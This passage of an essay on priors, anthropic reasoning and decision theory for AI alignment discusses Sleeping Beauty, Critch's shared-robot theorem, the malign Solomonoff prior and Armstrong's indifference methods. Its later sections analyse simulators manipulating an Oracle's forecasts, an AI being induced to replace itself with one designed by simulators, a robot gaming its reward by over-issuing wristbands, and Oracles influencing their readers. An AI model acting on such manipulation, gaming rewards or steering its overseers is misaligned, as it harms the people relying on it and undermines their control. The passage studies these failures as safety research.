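| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whatever the weather turns out to be, so the first is a bad set of credences even for someone who never makes decisions. In general, for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate in every possible world.

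The same measure separates the original walker from the reweighted one. If it rains on 60 per cent of days, the original walker, who always gives rain a probability of 0.6, has an average squared error of 0.24, and the reweighted walker, who always gives it 0.75, has one of about 0.26. They choose equally well, but the reweighted walker's numbers are less accurate. A realist about belief will say that the reweighted walker's 0.75 is either a bad belief or not a belief at all.

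Accuracy is less help in choosing a prior over whole worlds. If only one world is real, the most accurate prior gives that world a probability of one, but nobody could know in advance which world that is. If all worlds are real, a prior about which one I am in is accurate for some of its holders and inaccurate for others. To measure its overall accuracy, we would have to average over those holders, which requires the very weights on worlds we were looking for.

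Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that Joyce's argument also doesn't connect credences to choices. Representation theorems do connect them, but give no reason to think that the probabilities they construct from someone's preferences are her degrees of belief. Easwaran would rather start with the credences that accuracy supports and derive from them what a person ought to prefer.

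Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 against reading beliefs off preferences. He went further than the exchange by showing that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. We can illustrate this by measuring belief on a scale from 1 to 10, multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. The walker's belief in rain is then 6.4 and his belief in no rain is 4.6. These add to 11, but his belief in "rain or no rain" is only 10, so his degrees of belief violate the addition law of probability. He can still use them to choose if, for each option, he multiplies each utility by his belief in the world, adds the results and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities. Taking the umbrella scores 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 − 10 = 45, and leaving it scores 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36. These are nine times the original 5 and 4. He makes all the same choices, but by this description he neither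 has probabilities nor maximises expected utility.

A realist can reply that this is like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Zynda's example and asks when two such descriptions are different theories of someone's mind and when they are the same theory in different notations. The reply is convincing for the scale from 1 to 10, which preserves all the walker's comparisons of likelihood. It doesn't work for the exchange, because April and Autumn disagree about comparisons such as whether alignment research is more likely to work than a ten-sided die is to land on 3 twice in a row. No change of scale can remove that disagreement, so if they have credences at all, their credences differ.

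Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that using the theorems to define degrees of belief yields a definition that is either inaccurate or uninteresting. The case of the devastated Mr Smith illustrates both problems. If "belief" has its ordinary meaning, the definition is inaccurate, because it implies that he is certain his wife will survive. If we stipulate that his belief is whatever number the theorem produces, it becomes true that he is certain, but this no longer gives his wife the information she wants.

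The theorems may still be useful for measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish the problem of measuring beliefs and desires from the problem of justifying claims about what rational ones are like. Bets can measure beliefs when money has a constant value, even if beliefs aren't dispositions to bet. The realist seems to have the better case for credences about rain, which people can check against records and where they can say what they expect. The realist's case is much weaker for the ultimate prior, because there is nothing to check it against.

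### Correcting beliefs and leaving values alone

Some proposals for AI would treat a prior quite differently depending on whether it is a belief or a degree of care. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, for example, would correct people's beliefs but largely respect their values, so it needs a principled way to separate the two.

The two walkers put the chance of rain at 60 and 75 per cent but always make the same choice, because the second walker's utilities are reweighted to offset the difference. Suppose a well-meaning AI knows that the true chance is 60 per cent and corrects the second walker's probability but leaves his utilities alone. He may then choose differently from the first walker, even though his choices matched before the correction.

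| | Take the umbrella | Leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Original walker | 5 | 4 |
| Reweighted walker, before correction | 6.25 | 5 |
| Reweighted walker, after correction | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

The corrected walker leaves his umbrella at home, while the original walker, who already had the right probability, takes his. The AI has helped the walker if he really did overestimate the chance of rain and care twice as much about what happens on dry days. But if the original description was true, he never made the error that the AI corrected. His choices about the umbrella can't show which description is true. In Jeffrey's theory even his preferences about news may not settle it, because a rotation can mix the probability and utility functions there too.

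The man who expects his wishes to start working tomorrow is a harder case, because he has made no mistake in conditioning. If his prior is a belief, an AI of this kind should presumably replace it with a better one, but if it is a degree of care, the AI should respect it as much as his taste in music.

People can still argue about a prior if it is a value. In the discussion of his four readings, Dai said that people can have reasons for their preferences, even if arguments in moral philosophy are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. A critic replied that an agent with goals should never want others to change them. Dai answered that this might be true of an ideally rational agent, but that humans don't have well-defined preferences to protect. He said he didn't know what many of his own preferences should be, and couldn't think of a way to find out except by listening to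 arguments. So the reading someone accepts affects which arguments he will listen to about his prior.

### One robot for two owners

Whether a prior is called a belief or a degree of care also matters when people with different priors share an agent. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Each party judges policies by its own prior and utility function.

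In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half a cake and 0 to no cake. They disagree only about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks it is 90 per cent likely to look red and 10 per cent likely to look green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

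A robot that gives fixed weights to its owners' utilities can't follow such a policy. With a weight above 2/3 for Alice it always gives her the cake, with a weight below 1/3 it always gives it to Bob, and in between it always splits it. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but Critch shows that no way of breaking the ties is as good for both owners.) His theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, after each series of observations, it maximises the sum of the owners' expected utilities with weights proportional to

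w × P(observations),

where w is the owner's initial weight and P is the probability that this owner gave to what the robot has seen. The robot also uses each owner's own beliefs to work out that owner's expected utility.

Suppose the initial weights are equal and the robot sees red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| After seeing red | Weighted sum |
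|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 |
| All to Bob | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

The robot gives Alice the cake. If it had seen green, the weights would have been reversed and Bob would have got the cake. As in a bet, the owner who predicted better gets more of what they want.

The proof treats the two owners as a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. A hidden coin, weighted by the initial w's, lands on either Alice's side or Bob's, and this determines whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility function is the right one. A policy is Pareto optimal for the owners exactly when it is optimal for this imaginary agent under some choice of weights. The agent learns about the coin by conditioning, so its probability for Alice's side rises whenever her predictions do better than Bob's.

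An owner's weight can therefore be read either as how much the robot cares about that owner or as its credence that the owner is right about both the world and what matters. Critch calls the hidden coin a fiction and notes that many people would regard mixing facts and values like this as a mistake. But he suggests that if some people's minds work roughly this way, a shift of weight towards one set of values might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question.

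The exchange formula can also remove the shifting weights. We give both owners a prior of 50 per cent for red and adjust their utilities to compensate. We multiply Alice's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the cake looks red and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it looks green, and Bob's by 0.2 and 1.8. With fixed, equal weights, giving Alice the whole cake after red is worth 1.8 × 30 = 54 in total, while splitting it is worth 1.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 40, so the robot again gives her the cake. This agrees with Critch's result that fixed weights are enough when the owners share beliefs. His theorem looks like a rule about rewarding good predictions if we put the difference between Alice and Bob in their priors, and like ordinary fixed weighting if we put it in their utilities.

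Whether the policy is good for Alice and Bob depends on whether the 90 per cents are beliefs or degrees of care. If they are beliefs, an onlooker who thinks red and green equally likely will say that each owner can expect only 0.5 × 30 = 15 from the bet and would get 20 from sharing. Both have agreed to the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken, and an adviser who wanted to help would first tell them so. But if the 90 per cents are degrees of care, neither owner is mistaken. Alice cares mostly about worlds where the cake looks red and Bob about worlds where it looks green, and the policy gives each of them the cake in the worlds where they most want it.

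Critch assumes that the owners know each other's opinions and have stopped revising their own. If the opinions are beliefs, that is a strong assumption, because Bob's confidence in green may come from something he has seen and Alice hasn't. Critch notes that Alice might then give up some control over the robot in return for Bob's information. If the opinions are degrees of care, lasting disagreement is much easier to explain, because Alice learns nothing about how the cake will look from hearing which worlds Bob cares about.

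## How do beliefs about one's own location trade against care for copies?

Alice and Bob disagree about how the cake will look, which is a fact about the world. But someone can know everything about the world and still not know where in it she is. For example, a passenger who wakes on a night train may know the whole timetable but not which station she is passing. This uncertainty is harder to handle when several people in one world have exactly the same experiences. What each of them should do may then depend on how much she cares about the others, as well as on which of them she thinks she is.

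### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

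"Halfers" answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because she could be waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails or on Tuesday after tails, and she sees nothing that favours one of these over the others. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails.

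Suppose she then learns that it is Monday. A thirder drops the Tuesday waking and gives heads a probability of 1/2. A halfer started with 1/2 for Monday after heads and 1/4 for each waking after tails, so her probability for heads rises to 2/3, which seems too high for a fair coin. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) describes the dispute as a clash between three plausible ideas: that heads has a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, that it still does when she learns it is Monday, and that she should update in the usual way.

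### What Beauty will pay for a coupon

Armstrong avoids the dispute by asking what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Each extra pound is worth the same to her. Since she can't tell the wakings apart, she will buy the coupon every time or never. Armstrong assumes that she can commit on Sunday to a maximum price.

Let the price be £x. After heads she buys one coupon and loses x. After tails she buys two and gains 1 − x on each. If she adds up the value at every waking, the policy of buying is worth

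½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she will pay up to 2/3. But suppose she regards the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as different people and wants to make their average gain as large as possible. Buying is then worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she will pay only up to 1/2.

Both calculations use the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, but the Beauty who adds will bet as we would expect a thirder to, while the one who averages will bet like a halfer. We can redescribe the Beauty who adds using the exchange formula. If the factor is 2 for tails and 1 for heads, Z is 1.5, and the new probabilities are 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails. The utilities after tails halve, which turns the sum over two wakings into an average. The score for buying becomes 2/3 − x, the old score divided by 1.5. So a Beauty who gives heads 1/2 and adds makes the same purchases as one who gives heads 1/3 and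 averages.

Paying 2/3 also doesn't show whether she is a thirder, because the price depends partly on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist counts only her current purchase. An evidential decision theorist also counts the purchase at the other waking, since buying now is evidence that she buys then. If both care equally about every waking, their highest prices are as follows.

| Probability of heads | Counts this purchase only | Counts both purchases |
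|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The Beauty who pays 4/5 counts the second waking twice, in the probability and in the payoff. Using the probabilities she held on Sunday, she loses an average of 20p per experiment. The two Beauties who pay 2/3 illustrate Armstrong's point that we can't work out either a Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from her actions alone.

### Who counts as a copy

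The most Beauty will pay for a coupon also depends on what she means by "herself". In another version of the problem, nobody exists before the toss. After heads, a machine creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and after tails it creates both. If Beauty is selfish and identifies herself with her body, buying coupons loses her x in the quarter of cases where the machine creates only her, nothing in the quarter where it creates only Snow White, and gains her 1 − x in the half where it creates both. Her expected gain is ½ − 3x/4, so she will pay up to 2/3. But if she thinks that whoever exists after heads is her, because that person has the same mind, she loses x in half the cases and will pay only up to 1/2.

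If she averages over other people as well as her copies, her price rises with the number of other people. It is 1/2 if there are none, 4/7 if there is one, and about 0.66 if there are a hundred. Halfers have a similar difficulty, because they treat Beauty as a random member of some reference class of observers, and their probabilities can change when they enlarge the class. Armstrong suggests that choosing a reference class is much like choosing whom to care about.

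Armstrong treats two older puzzles in the same way. One is Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who must bet on whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. Physics favours neither, but thirder reasoning favours worlds with more people in the philosopher's position. If the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion, he will bet on the large one at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong thinks these odds are absurd for a selfish philosopher, who should bet at even odds. He thinks they are reasonable for one who adds up everybody's gains, because in the large universe a trillion trillion philosophers win the bet together.

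The doomsday argument uses halfer reasoning to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, because each of us is more likely to be one of a small group than one of a large group. Suppose 200 billion people will ever live if humanity survives some danger and 100 billion if it doesn't, and that the chance of survival is 1/2. Someone who cares about average wellbeing is offered a choice between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. She prefers the coin coupon, because a pound raises the average half as much when there are twice as many people. She values the survival coupon at two thirds of the other, as if she thought humanity had only a 1/3 chance of surviving, even though she knows that the two events are equally likely.

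### Is there still a question about heads?

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. A natural reply is that he has changed the subject, since the price someone will pay for a bet is not the same as her credence. Suppose a gambler who stays awake and remembers everything has agreed to buy one coupon if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. He will also pay up to 2/3 for each, but he is sure that the chance of heads is 1/2. His price reflects the probability multiplied by the number of coupons. Beauty can ask how likely heads is even if nobody offers her a bet, and halfers and thirders will still give her different answers.

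That reply seems right, but it doesn't establish which answer is correct. We might hope to settle this by comparing accuracy, since the original walker's beliefs about rain scored better on that measure than the reweighted walker's. The table gives the expected squared error of Beauty's credence in heads.

| Credence in heads | Errors added up over wakings | Errors averaged over wakings |
|---|---|---|
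| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |

The thirder is more accurate if we add up her errors, and the halfer is more accurate if we average them. We therefore have to choose between adding and averaging errors, as Beauty had to do with money.

Arguments from betting have a similar weakness. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that, in decision problems where payoffs add up, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximises her overall expected payout, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. This is an advantage for a Beauty who wants the largest total, but not necessarily for one who averages. The paper starts from a game in which, Shaw argues, the thirder makes the wrong decision and the halfer makes the right one under either causal or evidential decision theory. Some philosophers have defended halfers by making them evidential decision theorists,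 but *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) argues that such Beauties will accept bets that are certain to lose them money overall.

What an agent should believe about its own location seems to be a separate question from how much it cares about its copies, but the usual methods of answering the first question work only after we decide how to count wakings.

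### An Oracle that thinks it is simulated

Beauty has at most one copy, and no reason to think it matters less than she does. An AI might have many copies, most of them in computer simulations where little depends on what it does. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes predictions and always tries to make them accurate. An alien civilisation is demanding territory, and humanity asks the Oracle how likely humanity's President is to approve of the outcome in ten years' time if humanity fights, and how likely if it gives in.

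The Oracle expects humanity to win a war easily. But it considers that an advanced civilisation elsewhere could simulate an Oracle facing this question, and that this would take little computation because only the Oracle and its observations need simulating. For each real Oracle there may be millions of simulated ones, so it is probably simulated. The simulators might be trying to influence real Oracles that reason in this way. If the aliens' values are more common than humanity's among civilisations that can run simulations, the simulators probably want humanity to give in. They will therefore show the Oracle a satisfied President if humanity gives in and an angry one if it fights.

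Suppose 99 of every 100 Oracles are simulated, and give the President's reactions some illustrative numbers.

| | Approval if unsimulated | Approval if simulated | The Oracle's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 95% | 0% | about 1% |
| Give in | 10% | 100% | about 99% |

The real Oracle gives the same forecasts as the others, and humanity hands over its planets without the simulators ever having to contact anyone in the real world.

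Matolcsi sees two mistakes here. One is overlooking that the Oracle and the humans should have different views about where they are. A farmer on the border has good evidence that he isn't in a simulation containing only the Oracle, since such a simulation wouldn't include him. He thinks the bigger mistake was asking for probabilities at all, because much more depends on the decision in the real world than in a small simulation, and the forecasts don't reflect this difference.

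### Why a simplicity prior might favour simulations

Matolcsi's argument counts Oracles, which doesn't work if there are infinitely many of each kind. They then need to be weighted, and the simplicity prior is one way to do that. Paul Christiano had already argued in 2016 that this prior may be "malign" because it gives simulators too much influence, and Xu (2020) set out the argument at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

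In the interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considers an AI that uses a simplicity prior to predict its own observations. For this AI, a complete hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and what Kosoy calls a bridge rule, which picks out the AI's observations from everything else in the universe. The laws may be short, but a rule that leads from quantum fields to the pixels of one particular camera is very long, so the prior gives very little weight to the ordinary hypothesis that combines them.

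Suppose a universe with simple laws contains intelligent beings who want to influence ours. They simulate the AI and record its observations somewhere easy to describe, such as in their equivalent of electron spins. The hypothesis that the AI is in their simulation doesn't have to describe these beings separately, because they arise from the laws of their universe. It still needs a bridge rule, but a much shorter one. If this hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall than the ordinary one, the AI will consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

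Evidence can't help the AI rule out the simulation hypothesis until it is too late, because the simulators can show it exactly what it would see in our universe up to some crucial moment. They then arrange for it to expect something terrible if it doesn't replace itself with an AI they have designed, or something wonderful if it does. When the expected outcome doesn't arrive, the simulation hypothesis is refuted, but the replacement is already in control.

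It is hard to say how seriously to take this. Kosoy's 100 bits can't be checked because nobody knows which short programs produce an AI's observations, and the answer also depends on the choice of universal machine. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, wrote that the argument had never made sense to them. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, had earlier reasoned that if a good prior takes the simulators seriously then so should we, in which case "it’s not really an attack at all", but he has since changed his mind to some extent. Full simplicity priors are also impossible to compute, though Matolcsi replies that an Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about who might be simulating it. He doubts that any of this matters in the near future, since a truthful Oracle is difficult to build for more ordinary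 reasons.

### Worlds that look alike

Even with finite numbers, counting simulations isn't enough to give someone a 99 per cent chance of being simulated. Suppose the walker with the umbrella wears a green coat, and he knows that a later civilisation will simulate 99 people much like him, each in a coat of some other colour. He can see that his coat is green, so he knows he is the original. We can likewise rule out being in most simulations our descendants might run of the past. They will get details wrong, such as which books stood on which shelf, so nobody in them will see exactly what we see.

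A better argument compares different worlds. If there could be a world where the original wears green and the simulated people wear the other 99 colours, there could also be one where the original wears brown and one of the simulated people wears green. Suppose there are 100 such worlds, one for each colour the original might wear, and the walker's prior gives them equal probability. Each world contains one person in a green coat, who is the original in one world and simulated in the other 99. The walker should then be 99 per cent confident that he is simulated.

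The 99 per cent figure therefore depends on a prior over worlds that look the same from inside. It isn't clear how similar two worlds must be before the walker should give them equal weight. If the simulators never intervene, the walker can't use observations to correct the weights. On Dai's fourth reading of a prior, equal weights would mean only that the walker cares equally about all 100 worlds.

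### Valuing only the unsimulated world

Suppose the 99 per cent is right and an AI values only what happens in the unsimulated world. All its copies see the same things and make the same choice between spending the day repairing a dam and playing chess. In the unsimulated world, the repair is worth 10 and the game is worth nothing. In a simulation, the dam never bursts, so the repair is worth nothing, but somebody enjoys the game, which would be worth 3 if the AI valued what happens there.

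| | Repair the dam | Play chess |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations count fully | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 |
| Simulations don't count | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Certain that it is unsimulated | 10 | 0 |

The AI in the second row thinks it is almost certainly in a simulation, but it still repairs the dam. Its scores are 0.01 times those of the AI in the third row, so the two always make the same choice. It would repair the dam even if it thought its chance of being outside a simulation was one in a billion. As in Armstrong's original method for controlling an AI, indifference to some worlds has the same effect as ruling them out.

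Simulations needn't be completely worthless for this to work. If the AI values effects in them at a thousandth of the same effects in the unsimulated world, its odds of 99 to 1 in favour of being simulated have the force of 0.099 to 1. It then acts like an AI that cares equally about both and thinks it has a 9 per cent chance of being simulated. In that case the repair scores 0.1 and the game about 0.003. (The same arithmetic applies to an AI that thinks it is probably in a test.)

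While writing his post, Matolcsi thought he was probably in a small simulation that would end when he finished, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. But if a friend offered him a $100 bet on the message appearing, he would refuse. He would have no use for his winnings because the simulation would be about to end, and if he lost, he would be $100 poorer in a world where money can do some good. The friend couldn't infer from his refusal what he expects to see, just as no one could infer from the devastated Mr Smith's bets how likely he thought his wife was to die. Matolcsi says he makes nearly all his decisions "as if I was living in base reality", meaning the unsimulated world.

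He makes exceptions for very large simulations and for creators who offer rewards in their own universe. In those cases, he thinks it would be reasonable to take the creators' wishes into account. He regards that as a fair deal, whereas the Oracle was tricked.

A reader of the post wanted to go further and deny that there is any fact about where one is. On this view, a person is in many places at once and cares more about some of their effects than others. Matolcsi replied that expected values still make sense if one adds up the effects of every being whose decision matches one's own. The reader answered that calculating those effects would still require a prior over worlds. That seems correct, because not caring about simulations removes their influence on a choice but doesn't determine how to weight unsimulated worlds against each other.

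### Agents that have to learn their values

The AI repaired the dam because it already knew that only the unsimulated world mattered to it. Some proposed AI systems would instead have to learn what to value from their surroundings. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, an AI observes what people do and infers what they want.

Suppose an alien superintelligence, Mu, simulates such an AI. In the simulation, Mu can replace people with puppets that look human but behave so as to teach the AI Mu's goals. If the AI is 99 per cent confident that it is in this simulation, it is also 99 per cent confident that it ought to do what Mu wants. If serving Mu is worth 1 when Mu's goals are the right ones, and serving people is worth 1 when theirs are, serving Mu scores 0.99 and serving people scores 0.01. The AI can't give Mu's goals zero weight, because it doesn't yet know that they are worth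 nothing. Utility has no natural unit, so someone has to choose how much being right about people's goals is worth relative to being right about Mu's, and there is no neutral way to choose.

One answer is that Mu can tamper only with the simulated copies. An AI in the real world that ignored all simulation hypotheses would observe real people and learn the right values. The simulated copies would learn the wrong ones, but nothing they did would matter to us. But the designers would have to specify precisely which hypotheses to ignore. In a simplicity prior, a program that computes the laws of a universe has no label indicating that simulators will evolve there. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of notes, Kosoy suggests that an "atheist prior" that excludes simulations might be possible in principle but could be very difficult to engineer in practice.

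In her interview with Filan, Kosoy describes a different remedy, developed with Alexander Appel. The AI's hypotheses would describe the universe from outside, with no special place for the AI. It would then search each universe for places where its own program is running, and expect to see whatever inputs the program receives there. An ordinary hypothesis would no longer need a long bridge rule, so simulators couldn't gain an advantage by offering a shorter one. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that different agents of this kind in the same universe would come to agree, and that an AI would then not conclude it was simulated when the people around it had no reason to.

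### Predictors without a utility function

A system that only makes predictions has no utilities to adjust. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a machine that receives a sequence of bits from a sensor and has to predict the next ones. Someone in a sealed room will produce those bits after thinking for a year, and people want to know the result sooner. If the machine gives simulators most of the weight, the simulators will mostly determine its prediction. Kosoy argues that making an AI a pure predictor doesn't protect anyone, because the simulators need only choose a prediction that will lead people to do something irreversible.

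One reader of Matolcsi's post proposed giving the Oracle the goal of accurately answering its makers in the unsimulated world, so that it wouldn't care how well it did in simulations. This works mathematically. If the Oracle gives no weight to errors in simulations, its best forecasts are 95 per cent approval for fighting and 10 per cent for giving in. But it now has a utility function over its errors, and its designers must again define which world is unsimulated.

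To correct the original forecasts of 1 and 99 per cent themselves, the people who asked the question would need to know what probability the Oracle assigns to being simulated and what it expects the President to do if it is. They couldn't work out from the two forecasts alone that the Oracle expects them to win the war.

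## Can an AI act as if it were in another world, and could observers tell?

An AI that values only the unsimulated world will repair its dam even if it is almost certain that the dam is simulated. By choosing which worlds an AI values, designers can deliberately make it act as if it were in a world that it knows is probably not the actual one.

### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe one version of this, "effective disbelief", in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They want an agent to behave as if some event Z could never happen, even though it knows the true probabilities. The agent's reward depends on everything it has observed and done. Z has to be unriggable at every stage, whatever the agent has already observed.

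Their Theorem 13 states that two agents behave in the same way. The first maximises a reward R while treating Z as impossible. The second keeps the true probabilities, but its reward is R if Z doesn't happen and a constant c if Z does.

To prove this, let q be the probability that Z won't happen, given what the agent has observed so far. Let V be the expected value of R under some policy if Z doesn't happen. The first agent drops every history in which Z happens and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add to one. It therefore scores the policy at V. The second agent scores it at

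(1 − q)c + qV.

Since Z is unriggable, q is the same for every policy. The second agent's scores are the first agent's scores multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the two agents rank the policies in the same order.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the result with a coin. An agent that is certain of tails will bet against heads at any odds, and so will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same reward whatever it does when the coin lands heads. Suppose a bet pays 1 on tails and loses a million on heads. If c is 0, the second agent scores accepting at 0.5 and declining at 0. If c is 1,000, the scores are 500.5 and 500. It accepts both times, because the million never enters its calculation. (If the agent could influence the coin, q would differ between policies, and it could use something like the trick with the lottery ticket and the shutdown button.)

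Their longer example is a robot at a concert, which first decides who gets a wristband marked "18 and over" and later serves drinks. Half of the customers are adults, but two thirds look old enough. A human checks the ID of 1 per cent of customers and corrects any wrong wristband. The robot loses a point for each correction, each time it asks for ID itself, and each drink it serves to someone without a wristband. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with one. The robot soon gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. It expects 0.99 points per customer this way, against about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

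To stop this, the designers set the robot's whole reward to zero whenever no human checks the customer, an event they call Z. The robot then acts as if a human will check every customer. A customer who looks old enough has a two-thirds chance of being an adult, and the robot has these options for such a customer:

| | Expected reward if a human checks | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0.0033 |
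| Refuse one | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 | −0.0033 |

The first 2/3 in each row comes from drinks, because after a human check every adult has a wristband and nobody else does. Handing out extra wristbands no longer sells extra drinks, so the robot gives them only to customers who look old enough. It does this even though it knows that 99 per cent of customers will never meet the human.

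But the robot also acts on whatever else would be true if a human had checked everyone. In that world, a customer who still has her wristband at the bar has passed the check, so she is certainly an adult. In fact about a third of the customers with wristbands are under age, and the robot's own probabilities reflect this. Yet it would bet at any odds that a particular customer with a wristband is at least 18, if the winnings counted in its reward.

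### An agent that denies an assassination

Armstrong explores such side effects in *JFK was not assassinated*, a post about an agent whose prior gives zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If this agent had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it concludes that the films are fakes, the witnesses are deluded and the body belongs to a twin or an actor.

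As the agent repeatedly fails to expose the conspiracy, it comes to expect further failures, and gradually predicts new evidence much as other people do. Eventually it considers even a perfect conspiracy less likely than a single miracle, in which Lee Harvey Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. Suppose it first considers a conspiracy a billion times as likely as a miracle, and that each investigation would have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a conspiracy if there were one. After 30 failed investigations, it would consider the two explanations about equally likely, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

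By then the agent expects nearly the same future as someone who accepts the assassination. Its predictions are probably worst after a moderate amount of investigation, when it believes in astonishingly competent conspirators but hasn't yet given up on them. Armstrong concludes that a false belief can't be relied on to control an agent forever. By Theorem 13, this also applies to an agent that knows Kennedy was shot but gets a constant reward in every world where he was.

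Armstrong wanted to use disbelief on an Oracle, so that it would answer questions without trying to manipulate the people who read its answers. The Oracle's message is sent over a noisy wire, and its reward varies only in the rare worlds where noise erases the message before anyone reads it. The Oracle therefore plans as if no one will read the message, even though it expects people to read it.

One critic argued that the Oracle would also act on the implications of the erasure. If the Oracle learns that people read the message, then in the worlds it cares about, where noise erased the message, some mysterious process must have let people recover it. If an Oracle that believed in such a process would start trying to influence its readers, this one will too.

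Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that it happens only after the Oracle sees evidence that someone has read the message. Until then, a mysterious recovery is very unlikely even in the worlds the Oracle cares about, so the possibility has little effect on its plans. His solution is to switch the Oracle off or reset it before it can see that evidence.

In a numerical variant, a particular code of 100 binary digits will switch on a second AI. The first AI cares only about worlds where noise replaces whatever people send with random digits, and in those worlds the chance of getting the right code is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It therefore plans for the second AI to stay off. People send the code, and it almost certainly arrives intact. The first AI then acts as if noise had destroyed the code and recreated it by chance, because that is the only remaining possibility it cares about. It knew that it would probably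 have to reverse its plans, but it didn't prepare, because in nearly all the worlds where that happens, it doesn't care about the outcome.

Another critic worried that the agent might look for far-fetched ways to make its preferred world real. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0 in worlds where Kennedy was shot and about 100 in worlds where he wasn't, and the evidence leaves only a one in a trillion probability that he wasn't. Suppose also that a project to change the past by unknown physics has a one in a trillion chance of working. The project would add about 100 trillionths to the agent's expected reward. If it also lowered the agent's reward by 1 point in the worlds where Kennedy survived without it, that would subtract only 1 trillionth, so the agent would spend its life trying to change the past.

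Theorem 13 doesn't cover this agent, because by its own estimate the assassination is riggable. Raising the constant from 0 to 100 would remove the incentive, but the designers would have to know what the agent expects to choose that number. The critic's point seems serious to me for events in the distant past, where an agent might think of physics that its designers haven't considered.

A third reader thought the technical definition of a message being read might be too narrow. The Oracle would then still care about some worlds where its message influenced people without counting as read. In the worlds it cares about, it could think it very likely that people had seen the message before it entered the wire, and try to influence them through that earlier copy.

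These cases help explain why Armstrong prefers events like noise in a wire. He wants the Oracle's disbelief to change what it expects in the future but not what it thinks about the past, and random noise reveals almost nothing about what happened before it. The disbelief of the agent that denies the assassination instead distorts its view of the past and eventually leaves its view of the future almost unchanged.

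### Is this a false belief by another name?

Several readers asked how this differs from planting a false belief. One couldn't see a difference between an agent with a false belief and an indifferent agent when both see proof that the belief is false. The first concludes that its senses are faulty. The second knows that its senses are probably fine but acts on the small chance that they are faulty, because nothing else affects its reward.

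The reader who had raised the same question under *Utility vs Probability* kept asking for a case where the two methods lead to different outcomes. Armstrong eventually conceded that he wasn't sure the methods differed if the false belief was planted by changing the AI's prior.

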